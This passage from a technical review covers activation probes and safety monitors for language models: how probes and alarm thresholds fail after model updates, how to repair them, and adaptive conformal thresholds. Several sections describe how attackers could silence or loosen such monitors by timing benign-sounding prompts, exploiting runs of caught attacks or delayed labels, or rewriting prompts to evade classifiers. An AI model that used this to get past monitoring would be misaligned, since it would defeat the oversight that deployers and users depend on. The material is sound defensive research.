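Even probes that are kept out of training may stop working. In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained their Gemma model with DPO, using either a probe or an ordinary text classifier to choose the less toxic answer in each pair. New probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 after training with a single probe, but only 0.77 after training with the classifier. They ran each version once and warn that the results are noisy, so this is weak evidence that probes are the safer choice. It still suggests that a developer should check a probe after any training that changes the behaviour it detects.

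Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on whether ordinary training would work as well. With 750 answer pairs, DPO lowered Mistral's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.15, while training against updated probes lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.06. On Llama, DPO reached only 0.52, while updated probes reached between 0.05 and 0.22. For a model like Mistral, a developer could reasonably accept DPO's slightly higher score and keep the probe as an independent test.

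## Activation probes after a model update

Training a model against a probe pushes its activations towards the safe side of the probe's boundary. Ordinary updates don't do this, but they can still move the activations by accident. The probe may then rank harmful prompts above benign ones less reliably. Alternatively, it may rank them as well as before, but with every score shifted relative to the alarm threshold. These problems need different repairs, and a team that checks for only one can easily miss the other.

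### Which updates spoil the ranking

Duan compared two cheap ways to alter a finished model, quantisation and LoRA.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so each weight moves to one of them. The aim is to do this without changing the model's outputs much.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model without retraining all its weights. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to produce W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Duan used, B and A together contain 131,072. The developer can keep BA separate or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the same kind of addition on top of a quantised model.

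Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Each task had five probes at each of six layers. Duan then applied up to twelve updates to each model and scored the same test prompts with the unchanged probes, which gave 2,520 tests. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop.

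| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The separate and merged versions of LoRA failed in almost exactly the same tests, so the damage comes from the new weights, not from how the developer serves them.

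The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is too large to be due to chance, even though the tests overlap a lot because they cover only 84 combinations of model, task and update, each repeated for 30 probes. The gap between LoRA and QLoRA is less convincing because the subject of the fine-tuning could explain some or all of it. All the QLoRA runs used safety fine-tuning, while the LoRA figures average over general, safety and privacy fine-tuning.

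The task mattered about as much as the update.

| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe or only sounds unsafe | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

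Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which the model may represent along directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. The updates that also trained the models to remove personal information hurt the personal-information probes most. But fine-tuning on a probe's subject doesn't always damage the probe. Safety fine-tuning left the probes in the last row fairly stable.

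A small drop in AUROC can hide a large drop in detection, as the last column shows. High-stakes probes typically lost only 0.014 of AUROC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate their detection rate fell by nearly 12 points. Duan built the high-stakes prompts from templates, so the exact figure may not carry over to real traffic.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also trained models to predict the change in AUROC before anyone tests the updated model. These predictors used information a deployer already has, such as the kind of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes of activations were. Duan measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictor puts the tests in the right order and 0 if its order is no better than random.

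For a family of updates absent from its training data, the best predictor reached 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model absent from its training data, it reached 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the best table. The predictor hardly helped in the second comparison, which matters more to most deployers because their model won't be one of Duan's two.

Prediction is most useful to a company with many probes and many customised models. If it could recheck only 30% of its probes, ranking them by predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives Duan tried. For a company with a handful of probes, it's easier to rescore the stored test prompts after every update.

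### Mapping the new activations back

If an update has moved the activations but kept the distinction that the probe needs, the deployer can leave the probe alone and undo the movement. This is realignment:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, and record the activations at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a map that turns each updated activation into an approximation of the old one.
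3. Apply the map to the activations of every new prompt before passing them to the old probe.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and the old model represents harmful prompts as (2, 0) and benign ones as (−2, 0). The probe's score is the first number. If the updated model represents them as (0, 2) and (0, −2), the probe gives both a score of 0. A map that turns (a, b) into (b, −a) restores the old values. The deployer can find this map from pairs of old and new activations on the same prompts, without knowing which prompts are harmful.

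Duan tried realignment in 216 tests, and in 111 of them the probe needed repair. Realignment succeeded in all 111, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. Most results were much better than this lenient criterion required. For example, probes for personal information returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that old and new activations came from different prompts, the map made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching activations by prompt.

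For many probes, refitting on labelled data seems a better first repair than realignment, although Duan treats realignment as the low-effort repair and refitting as the last resort. A developer who kept the original labelled prompts can refit the probe without new labels, as in the training experiments with refitted probes. In 42 tests, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Realignment makes more sense when the labelled prompts are no longer available, or when many probes read the same layer, because one map works for all of them. It also avoids relabelling when the labels depend on the model's behaviour, such as whether it will answer a question correctly.

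### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Shire and Kim froze both the probe and its alarm threshold. The probe read the layer that had worked best before the update, and the threshold was set to flag 1% of benign prompts. They tested 16 updates, each from one public model to its successor, and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. On a service with a million benign prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000.

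For example, suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new benign mean, so it flags 15% of benign scores. AUROC doesn't change, because the harmful scores also rise by 1.3.

If harmful scores start with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation, detection rises from 37% to 83%. In the Mistral test, the frozen probe's detection of harmful prompts rose similarly, from 39.6% to 79.1%, but at a false-alarm rate that few deployers would accept.

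Scores can also fall. When Shire and Kim replaced version 0.1 of Mistral's instruction-following model with version 0.2, false alarms fell by about 94% and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous because fewer false alarms look like an improvement, so the deployer may not notice that the probe now misses most harmful prompts.

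A wider spread of scores also raises the false-alarm rate. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, the same threshold flags 6% of benign prompts. Shire and Kim estimated how false-alarm rates changed using only the changes in the mean and standard deviation of benign scores. In 63 tests across several layers, their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true change 90% of the time, compared with 73% when they used the mean alone. The estimates were that close in only 17 of the 22 tests where the rate had really changed, so the exact shape of the distribution sometimes matters too.

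The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main tests and fell by at least half in one. It at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that started from a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, but in only two of the other nine, which started mostly from instruction-following models. The prompt format and some of the data also differed between the two sets of tests, so these results don't establish that a finished chat model is safer to update.

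A looser threshold doesn't remove the problem either. When Shire and Kim aimed for 5% false alarms, the rate at least doubled in five tests, compared with 10 at the stricter threshold. In the bell-curve example, the same shift of 1.3 would raise a 5% rate to 37%. That is a smaller multiple than the rise from 1% to 15%, but it adds many more false alarms.

### Why the subject of fine-tuning matters

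Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model themselves with LoRA, making one version from general instructions and two from safety data. On a logarithmic scale, the safety versions moved the false-alarm rate five to seven times as far from its target as the general version did. With one of the safety datasets, the rate reached 21 times the target at the worst layer after only 25 training steps. The error was no larger after 100 or 400 steps, so a short fine-tune isn't necessarily safe.

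Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. If so, making a model more cautious would also make its monitor raise more false alarms. They offer this as an interpretation, and they ran each fine-tune only once. One of the two safety datasets contained some of the test prompts, but the same pattern appeared with the other, which didn't.

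AUROC fell much less in these runs than in Duan's, with a median loss of about 0.009 compared with 0.037. Shire and Kim can't explain the difference, but it may come from the choice of activations. Duan read only the last token of the prompt and averaged results over six layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over all the tokens and used the best layer. At other layers, their losses reached 0.106. When they switched to the last token in the tests on instruction-following models, three tests changed category, including two that went from more false alarms, or about the same number, to fewer. The switch also led them to choose different layers, so the change of token alone may not explain these results. They still suggest that a deployer can't assume another probe on the same model will fail in the same direction.

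### Checking a probe after an update

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 tests. The tests that began from a base model covered many layers of the models. They counted a test as damaged if the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

One check applied Duan's criteria, raising an alert if AUROC had fallen by 0.05 or was below 0.70. Another estimated the new false-alarm rate from stored benign prompts. It fitted one bell curve to their scores before the update and another to their scores afterwards, then compared the share of each curve above the threshold. A simpler version counted how many stored prompts crossed the threshold. Another check used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect any difference between the old and new distributions of benign scores.

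| Check | Damaged tests flagged | Undamaged tests cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counted false-alarm rate | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule did badly because it measures the wrong thing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was too sensitive, since almost any update changes the scores a little and many of those changes don't affect the alarm. Comparing the activations directly was also unreliable. In an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, a standard similarity measure stayed above 0.99 at every layer (1 is a perfect match), but the false-alarm rate roughly tripled.

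Counting and estimating worked about equally well. Counting is easier to explain, but it is noisy. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% rate, the expected count is 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, so a single count can easily be 7 or 13. The estimate uses every score instead of only the few near the threshold, but it depends on the scores roughly following a bell curve. A deployer with several thousand stored prompts can use the count instead.

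Neither check measures how well the probe detects attacks. Measuring that still requires labelled harmful prompts, but old ones are enough to show whether the update has made the probe worse at detecting familiar attacks.

### Realignment or a threshold reset?

Resetting the threshold means scoring stored benign prompts on the updated model and choosing a threshold that 1% of them exceed. This needs no new labels and leaves the probe unchanged. In the nine tests that began from a base model, it brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

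Those averages come from many random splits of the data, and a deployer has only one split. With 1,000 stored prompts, the true rate after a reset has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so it will often be as low as 0.7% or as high as 1.3%. With 10,000 prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points.

Realignment preserved AUROC in every test, but when Shire and Kim kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate often missed its target. They tried ridge regression, which fits a flexible map with a penalty on large coefficients, and the Procrustes method, which can only shift, rotate and reflect the activations. They ran 27 tests, nine of them on their own fine-tunes. The false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

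This seems to contradict Duan, who found that realignment repaired every stale probe and that none needed its scores recalibrated. But Duan judged repairs by AUROC, which doesn't change if all the scores shift or stretch together, so it couldn't have shown that a probe needed recalibration. Shire and Kim had no probes that ranked examples badly, so their results can't show how much realignment helps when the ranking has failed.

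The bell curve can show both problems. Suppose an update raises every score by 1.3 and also narrows the gap between the harmful and benign means from 2 to 1.5. Realignment restores the original ranking, but the map shrinks all the scores by a fifth, which can happen when regression can't predict the old activations exactly.

| | AUROC | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |
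| After the update, no repair | 0.86 | 15.2% | 68% |
| Threshold reset only | 0.86 | 1.0% | 20% |
| Realignment only | 0.92 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Realignment, then a threshold reset | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |

Resetting the threshold fixes the false-alarm rate, but detection stays lower because the ranking is still damaged. Realignment fixes the ranking, but the old threshold is wrong for the mapped scores. The shrinkage here is only an illustration, and Shire and Kim's own tests of that explanation gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, a deployer who realigns or refits a probe should then choose the threshold again.

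When the update has preserved the ranking, the reset is usually enough. Detection after the reset was close to its old level or higher in seven of Shire and Kim's nine tests. The exceptions were the two tests of the Mistral update, where detection fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset on one dataset, and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other. These losses are approximate because the before and after rates average over different splits of the data. AUROC fell by only 0.004 to 0.006 in these two tests, so it's worth measuring detection even when AUROC looks fine.

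### Which prompts to use for the reset

The stored prompts need to resemble the benign prompts the deployed model receives. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which a reset on prompts from a different population left the false-alarm rate off target. The reset also depends on trusted reference data, so the deployer has to control who can add prompts to the stored set.

Deployers always have plenty of live traffic, and the simplest way to set a probe's threshold from it is to keep flagging the same share of all prompts as before the update. This works as long as the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5% in Shire and Kim's tests, the false-alarm rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target and detection dropped to between 21% and 32%.

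The original bell-curve example gives nearly the same answer. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, the probe flags 99 benign prompts and 37 harmful ones, or 136 in all. If 500 are harmful, the same threshold would flag 281 prompts. To get back to 136 flags, the deployer would have to raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 2.77, and the probe would then flag only 0.3% of benign prompts and 22% of harmful ones. The monitor would become less sensitive just as harmful prompts became more common. Methods that adjust a threshold continuously have to avoid the same problem.

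### How long can a probe last during training?

Models also change during long training runs, and the evidence on how well probes survive them seems to conflict.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant, restored the probes in all nine cases, so the model still contained the information. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the performance lost to drift. This suggests a Procrustes map may be too rigid after a lot of training, even though it kept false-alarm rates closer to target than ridge regression did in Shire and Kim's tests.

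Realignment can't restore information that the model no longer represents in a readable form. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra objective that kept the presence of certain words easy for a linear probe to read. New probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without that objective, new probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps about 0.8, close to the level in a model never trained with the objective. An outdated reading direction can't explain the fall, because Dingeto trained new probes at each stage.

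Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, report probes that kept their accuracy for much longer. These probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The best design was a small transformer that reads activations from every layer. One fitted to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after 200,000 training steps had an AUROC of 0.76 on that version and 0.75 on the last one, more than a million steps later. On Apertus 8B, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.74 over a similar number of steps.

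Probe design made a big difference. Another probe, which used LoRA to adapt the model's own weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same OLMo run. Simple linear probes reached only 0.58 even on the model version they were fitted to, so they had little accuracy to lose.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different models and probed for different things. Dingeto used small models, mostly with a single run of each experiment, and tested probes for specific content. Liu and colleagues used large models that had already trained for a long time, and tested probes for a broad property that may depend mostly on how hard the question is. Duan's results also suggest that probes for fine details lose accuracy sooner. None of these results show how many training steps a safety probe will stay accurate for, and learning rates and training data vary too much for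 steps to be a useful unit.

A probe can still rank well after the model changes but give inaccurate scores. Liu and colleagues damaged one version of OLMo 3 by adding random noise to its weights. The probe's AUROC was still 0.76. But the model's average success rate fell from 50% to 29%, while the probe's prediction fell only from 52% to 46%. A developer watching the predictions would have noticed a problem but greatly underestimated the damage.

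Linear probes can also keep working after the direction they detect has rotated substantially. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes to base models and applied them to successors made by distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. The direction that separates harmful from benign prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

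A probe that is 30 degrees off keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the gap between the class means, which in the bell-curve example would reduce AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89. The actual loss was smaller, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions along which prompts hardly vary. The angle is therefore a poor reason to discard a probe. But Shire and Kim report that when the same probes were applied to the distilled models at their default threshold, they flagged more harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, so the threshold would still have needed checking before use.

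## A threshold that corrects itself after each error

A threshold reset works after a software update because the deployer knows when the update happened. But users change their behaviour without notice, so a monitor's false-alarm rate can drift for weeks before anyone recalculates the threshold. A deployer can instead move the threshold slightly after every labelled prompt, depending on whether the monitor got that prompt wrong. The main guarantee for this method holds for any data, but it covers only the average error over a long period.

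### Calibrating once

The method builds on conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into decisions with a known error rate. Suppose a deployer has stored the scores of 999 benign prompts and will accept false alarms on 10% of benign prompts. The deployer sets the threshold at the 900th lowest score. If the next benign prompt comes from the same source as the stored ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top 100 places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. This requires only that the prompts be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely, so the scores don't need to follow a bell curve.

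Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated a safety monitor in a similar way. As a language model writes an answer, a second model scores how safe the text looks, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time that score falls below a fixed threshold. They used labelled examples to choose the threshold. In tests on mathematics solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit they had set.

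Their monitor needs no labels after calibration, but its guarantee assumes the calibration examples are exchangeable with the data it receives in use. The guarantee no longer holds when the policy or its users change, and Shire and Kim showed with model updates how far the false-alarm rate can then drift.

### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the threshold respond to errors. Call the share of stored benign scores above the threshold the level, α. After each new benign prompt, the level changes by

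α_next = α_now + η(α_target − error)

where error is 1 if the monitor flagged the prompt and 0 if it didn't. The deployer then moves the threshold to match the new level. With a 10% target and η = 0.005, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, which raises the threshold. A benign prompt that passes raises the level by 0.05 points. Nine passes therefore cancel one false alarm, and the level stays put on average when the monitor flags one benign prompt in ten.

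Gibbs and Candès designed the rule for forecasts, where an error means the true value fell outside the predicted range. The arithmetic is the same when an error means a false alarm.

### Why the average error approaches the target

The level always stays between −η and 1 + η, because each update moves it by less than η and any update made outside the range from 0 to 1 moves it back towards that range. When the level is below 0, the threshold is infinite, so the monitor flags nothing and the next update raises the level. When the level is above 1, the monitor flags everything and the next update lowers it.

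If E of T benign prompts set off the alarm, adding up all the updates gives

α_end = α₁ + η(T × α_target − E)

where α₁ is the starting level. Rearranging gives

E/T − α_target = (α₁ − α_end)/(ηT)

The left side is the gap between the average error and the target. Because α_end lies between −η and 1 + η, the size of the gap is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT)

With a target and starting level of 10%, η = 0.005 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points. With η = 0.05, it is about 0.2 points. The bound requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every prompt.

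The bound is less useful for a strict target. With a 1% target and η = 0.005, the bound is 2 percentage points after 10,000 benign prompts, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, three times the target. The bound falls to 0.1 points after about 200,000 benign prompts.

The proof also requires a monitor that can switch off completely. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the rule to safety analysis with learned simulators, states the guarantee only for an unclipped level. A deployer might prefer to keep the level above, say, 0.1% so that the monitor never switches off. If every new benign score then exceeded every stored one, the monitor would flag all benign prompts indefinitely.

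Gibbs and Candès tested the rule by predicting how much share prices would fluctuate, with a 10% target and η = 0.005. With a fixed level, the error rate strayed far from the target for four of the 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, it stayed close to the target for all 12. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by when their time zones would report. The fixed level produced too many errors whenever the reports moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive level kept the error rate near 10%.

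The rule can also correct excessive caution. *Green SARC* (2026) used short conversations to set cost limits for AI agents, then applied those limits to long ones. A fixed limit covered 98.8% of cases against a 90% target, so it rejected work needlessly. The adaptive rule, with η = 0.02, brought coverage back to 90.0%.

### What a correct average can hide

A larger η tightens the bound on the average but makes the threshold fluctuate more. The table assumes a 10% target and stable data that match the stored scores, so the level equals the true false-alarm rate. Each prompt's error is then random noise, and the level's standard deviation is √(0.09η/2).

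| η | Bound on the average after 10,000 prompts | Standard deviation of the level | False alarms in a row that silence the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.0 points | 0.7 points | 112 |
| 0.005 | 1.8 points | 1.5 points | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 points | 4.7 points | 3 |

At η = 0.05, the true false-alarm rate is often near 5% or 15%, even though nothing about the prompts has changed. That step is much worse for a 1% target, because a single false alarm moves the level from 1% to −3.95%, and the monitor then flags nothing until about 80 benign prompts have passed. An attacker could exploit this by sending a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, waiting for a reviewer to mark it as benign, and then sending a real attack.

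Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proved in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, with any constant step, the threshold will repeatedly reach points where it flags everything and points where it flags nothing, even on stable data. With a small step, these extremes could take so long to appear that they don't matter in practice.

These swings are hard to see in a rolling average. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, errors averaged over 1,000 observations varied less with a constant step of 0.05 than with the best fixed threshold. After a chance run of errors, the rule overcorrected and made further errors impossible for a while. With a perfect fixed threshold and a 10% error rate, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. Under the assumptions of the table, the rule with η = 0.05 reduces that to about 0.13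 points. A false-alarm rate that steady is a reason to suspect overcorrection.

The average false-alarm rate can be exactly right even when the monitor is useless. Suppose an update pushes every benign score above every stored one, and the harmful scores rise too. With η = 0.005, the monitor flags one prompt, the level drops below zero, and the next nine benign prompts pass while the level recovers. The false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, but whether the monitor flags a prompt depends only on when it arrives, so it catches about 10% of attacks. Replacing the stored scores with recent ones would fix this. Gibbs and Candès used recent scores throughout their share-price test. They warn that the quality of the predictions still depends on the underlying model.

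The rule is riskier when an error means a missed attack. Suppose the deployer tolerates 10% misses, and the level is now the share of stored harmful scores below the threshold. If the monitor catches 900 attacks in a row, the level climbs from 10% to 55%, because the rule loosens the monitor when there are too few errors. Attackers then find a new wording, and the next 100 attacks all get through. This brings the level back to 10%, and the average miss rate over the 1,000 attacks is exactly the 10% the deployer tolerates.

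Capping the level at the target prevents this loosening. The cap can only lower the level, so the sum in the proof still limits the number of misses. With η = 0.005, the miss rate can exceed 10% by at most 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 attacks. In the example, the monitor would miss 23 attacks instead of 100 before it started flagging everything. But it would raise more false alarms while attacks were easy to catch.

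### How large should the step be?

Gibbs and Candès also bounded the error at a typical moment, which is closer to what a deployer cares about. At any time there is an ideal level that would give exactly the target error rate. Let v be the average distance this ideal level moves between prompts. If a one-point change in the level never changes the true error rate by more than one point, the mean squared gap between the true rate and the target is at most

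v(1 + η)/η + η/2

The first term reflects lag and the second noise. The bound is smallest at

η = √(2v)

so the best step grows with the square root of the speed of the shift. A step of 0.005 suits an ideal level that moves 1.25 percentage points every 1,000 prompts. A step of 0.05 suits one that moves 100 times as fast.

This formula is more useful for comparing step sizes than for choosing one. At η = 0.005 and the matching v, the bound allows a typical gap of 7 percentage points, which is large compared with a 10% target. The proof assumes fixed stored scores and a simplified model of how the environment changes. In practice, nobody knows v, and it may change.

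### Running several step sizes at once

To avoid choosing one step in advance, Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, ran several and gave more weight to those that had recently done well:

1. Run eight copies of the rule, with steps of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.128. Each copy keeps its own level.
2. After each observation, find the highest level that would have avoided an error. With a 10% target, a copy whose level was too high loses 0.9 times the gap, and a copy whose level was too low loses 0.1 times the gap.
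3. Multiply each copy's weight by e^(−c × loss), where c is a constant. Then share a small part of the total weight equally, so that no copy's weight falls to zero.
4. Use the weighted average of the eight levels.

For a 10% target, the formula gives a c of about 2.8. With this value, if one copy's loss is lower than another's by 0.01 per observation, its relative weight grows about sixteenfold over 100 observations. The equal sharing of weight lets a copy with little weight recover quickly when conditions change.

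One long simulated series had small jumps, then large ones, then small ones again. The method raised its average step when the large jumps began and lowered it when they ended. An earlier method, which weighted old and recent performance similarly, reacted slowly to the large jumps and never lowered its step afterwards. On stable data, the new method did slightly worse than competing methods because it can't reduce its step to zero.

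Its long-run average can also miss the target slightly, since the proof for a single step size no longer applies to the weighted level. Gibbs and Candès found this bias too small to matter in their examples. The bias disappears if the method gradually gives old observations more influence, but the method then adapts more slowly.

### Shrinking the step and resetting it

Angelopoulos and colleagues used a single step size, η, that shrinks over time. After each observation, they added η(error − α_target) directly to the threshold, with η = t^(−0.6) at observation t. On stable data, the threshold settles at the right value and the error rate at each moment settles at α_target, which no constant step size can achieve.

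The long-run average still approaches the target for any data, but more slowly. If scores lie between 0 and 1, its distance from the target after T observations is at most (1 + η₁)/(η_T × T), where η₁ and η_T are the first and last step sizes. After 10,000 observations, this bound is 5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a constant step size of 0.05.

A small step also makes the monitor slow to recover from a shift. If benign scores suddenly rise by 0.2 after 10,000 prompts, it takes at least 56 false alarms for the threshold to catch up, and almost 900 if the rise comes after a million prompts.

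Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow the step to grow again after a shift. They proved that the average error still approaches the target if resets are rare enough and the step doesn't shrink too quickly between them. In their experiments, they reset the step after 10 errors in a row or 30 observations without an error. They compared four methods on about 3,000 forecasting series with a target error rate of 10%.

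| Method | Average error rate | Squared error of the threshold | Share of time with an infinite prediction range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step | 9.8% | 2.92 | 1.1% |
| Shrinking step | 10.0% | 2.37 | 0.7% |
| Shrinking step with resets | 11.5% | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Several weighted steps | 10.5% | 5.44 | 3.7% |

Resets gave the most accurate thresholds but the worst average error rate, so a team that compared only average error would have chosen a different method. The weighted steps performed much worse here than in Gibbs and Candès's own tests, so it's hard to say which remedy is better in general.

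The reset rule would need changing before a safety monitor could use it. With a true error rate of 10%, a run of 30 correct decisions occurs by chance about once every 226 observations. At a 1% target error rate, it occurs about once every 35, so the step would have little time to shrink between resets. A dedicated change detector might choose better times to reset, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) combines detection with an adaptive threshold.

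### Measuring performance against a moving target

Average error can't distinguish a threshold that follows the data from one that swings around the right value. *Dynamic regret* can, because it compares the learner's total loss with that of a comparator that makes the best choice at every step:

dynamic regret = total loss of the learner − total loss of the best choice at each step

For example, suppose the ideal threshold is 0 for the first 5,000 prompts and 1 for the next 5,000, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. The best single threshold is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 per prompt. It has no regret compared with other fixed thresholds, but its dynamic regret is 2,500.

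Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, worked out how small dynamic regret can be. They measured the total variation, V, by taking the largest change in the loss of any possible choice from one step to the next and adding up these changes. For convex losses and noisy gradients, the best achievable regret over T steps grows in proportion to

T^(2/3) V^(1/3)

This rate can be derived from a learner that starts afresh every B steps. Noise adds about √B of extra loss in each block, or about T/√B over all T/B blocks. Because the learner ignores data from earlier blocks, change adds at most about 2BV. With T = 10,000, V = 10 and blocks of 100 steps, noise adds about 1,000 and change about 2,000, leaving out constant factors. Blocks of 10 would raise the loss from noise to about 3,200, and blocks of 1,000 would raise the loss from change to 20,000. Choosing B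 = (T/V)^(2/3) makes both losses grow at the stated rate. A constant step size proportional to (V/T)^(1/3) gives the same rate.

Besbes and colleagues also proved that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. Eight times as much variation doubles the unavoidable regret. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the average extra loss never vanishes. An attacker who keeps changing tactics could put a monitor in this position. The self-correcting threshold would still meet its average-error target, so meeting that target is little evidence that the threshold is tracking the changes well.

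Their method needs to know V in advance, but *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives a method that reaches almost the same rate without knowing V, in a setting where the learner observes only the noisy result of its own choice. For the weighted steps, Gibbs and Candès proved a bound on the extra loss over any interval, based on how far the ideal level moved. The bound is loose for short intervals. Over 500 observations it allows an average extra loss of more than 0.7, while a perfectly calibrated threshold with a 10% target has an average loss of about 0.045.

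Dynamic regret is also harder to interpret when the policy is reactive, because it compares thresholds only on the prompts that arrived. A different threshold might have led attackers to send different prompts, so low regret doesn't mean that the monitor discouraged attacks or that another threshold would have attracted more.

### Which labels a safety monitor would need

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Labels after deployment | Change allowed |
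|---|---|---|---|
| One-off calibration | Expected error rate | None | None |
| Self-correcting threshold | Average error over a long period | One for each observation it uses | Any |
| Low dynamic regret | Extra loss against the best moving threshold | One for each observation it uses | Total variation must grow more slowly than T |

Labelling false alarms is manageable because reviewers need to check only the flagged prompts. A prompt that the monitor didn't flag can't be a false alarm, and the deployer can treat all unflagged prompts as benign with little error if attacks are rare. If reviewers didn't check the flagged prompts, a wave of attacks would raise the threshold, just as it does when a deployer keeps the share of flagged prompts constant.

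Missed attacks are harder to label, and Schirmer and colleagues consider the lack of safety labels during use a basic difficulty of monitoring. These labels are most valuable when attackers change their methods. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a safety classifier trained on ordinary prompts was 79% accurate on similar prompts but only 59% accurate on versions rewritten to evade it.

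Late labels can make a self-correcting threshold overshoot badly. Suppose labels arrive 100 benign prompts late, and an update pushes every benign score above every stored one. With a 10% target and η = 0.005, the monitor makes about 123 false alarms before the level falls below zero. The labels for the last 100 then arrive and push the level down to about −45%. The monitor flags nothing for roughly the next 1,000 benign prompts, so any attack sent during that time gets through. Yet the delay raises the bound on the average error after 10,000 prompts by only one percentage point.

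## Detecting that behaviour has changed

A self-correcting threshold adjusts to a change without signalling it, so nobody learns that the old calibration data no longer match the traffic. A change detector tracks a stream of scores or labels and raises an alarm when new values stop resembling past ones. Making the detector more sensitive shortens the detection delay (the number of observations between a change and its alarm) but causes more false alarms.

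### Adding up the evidence

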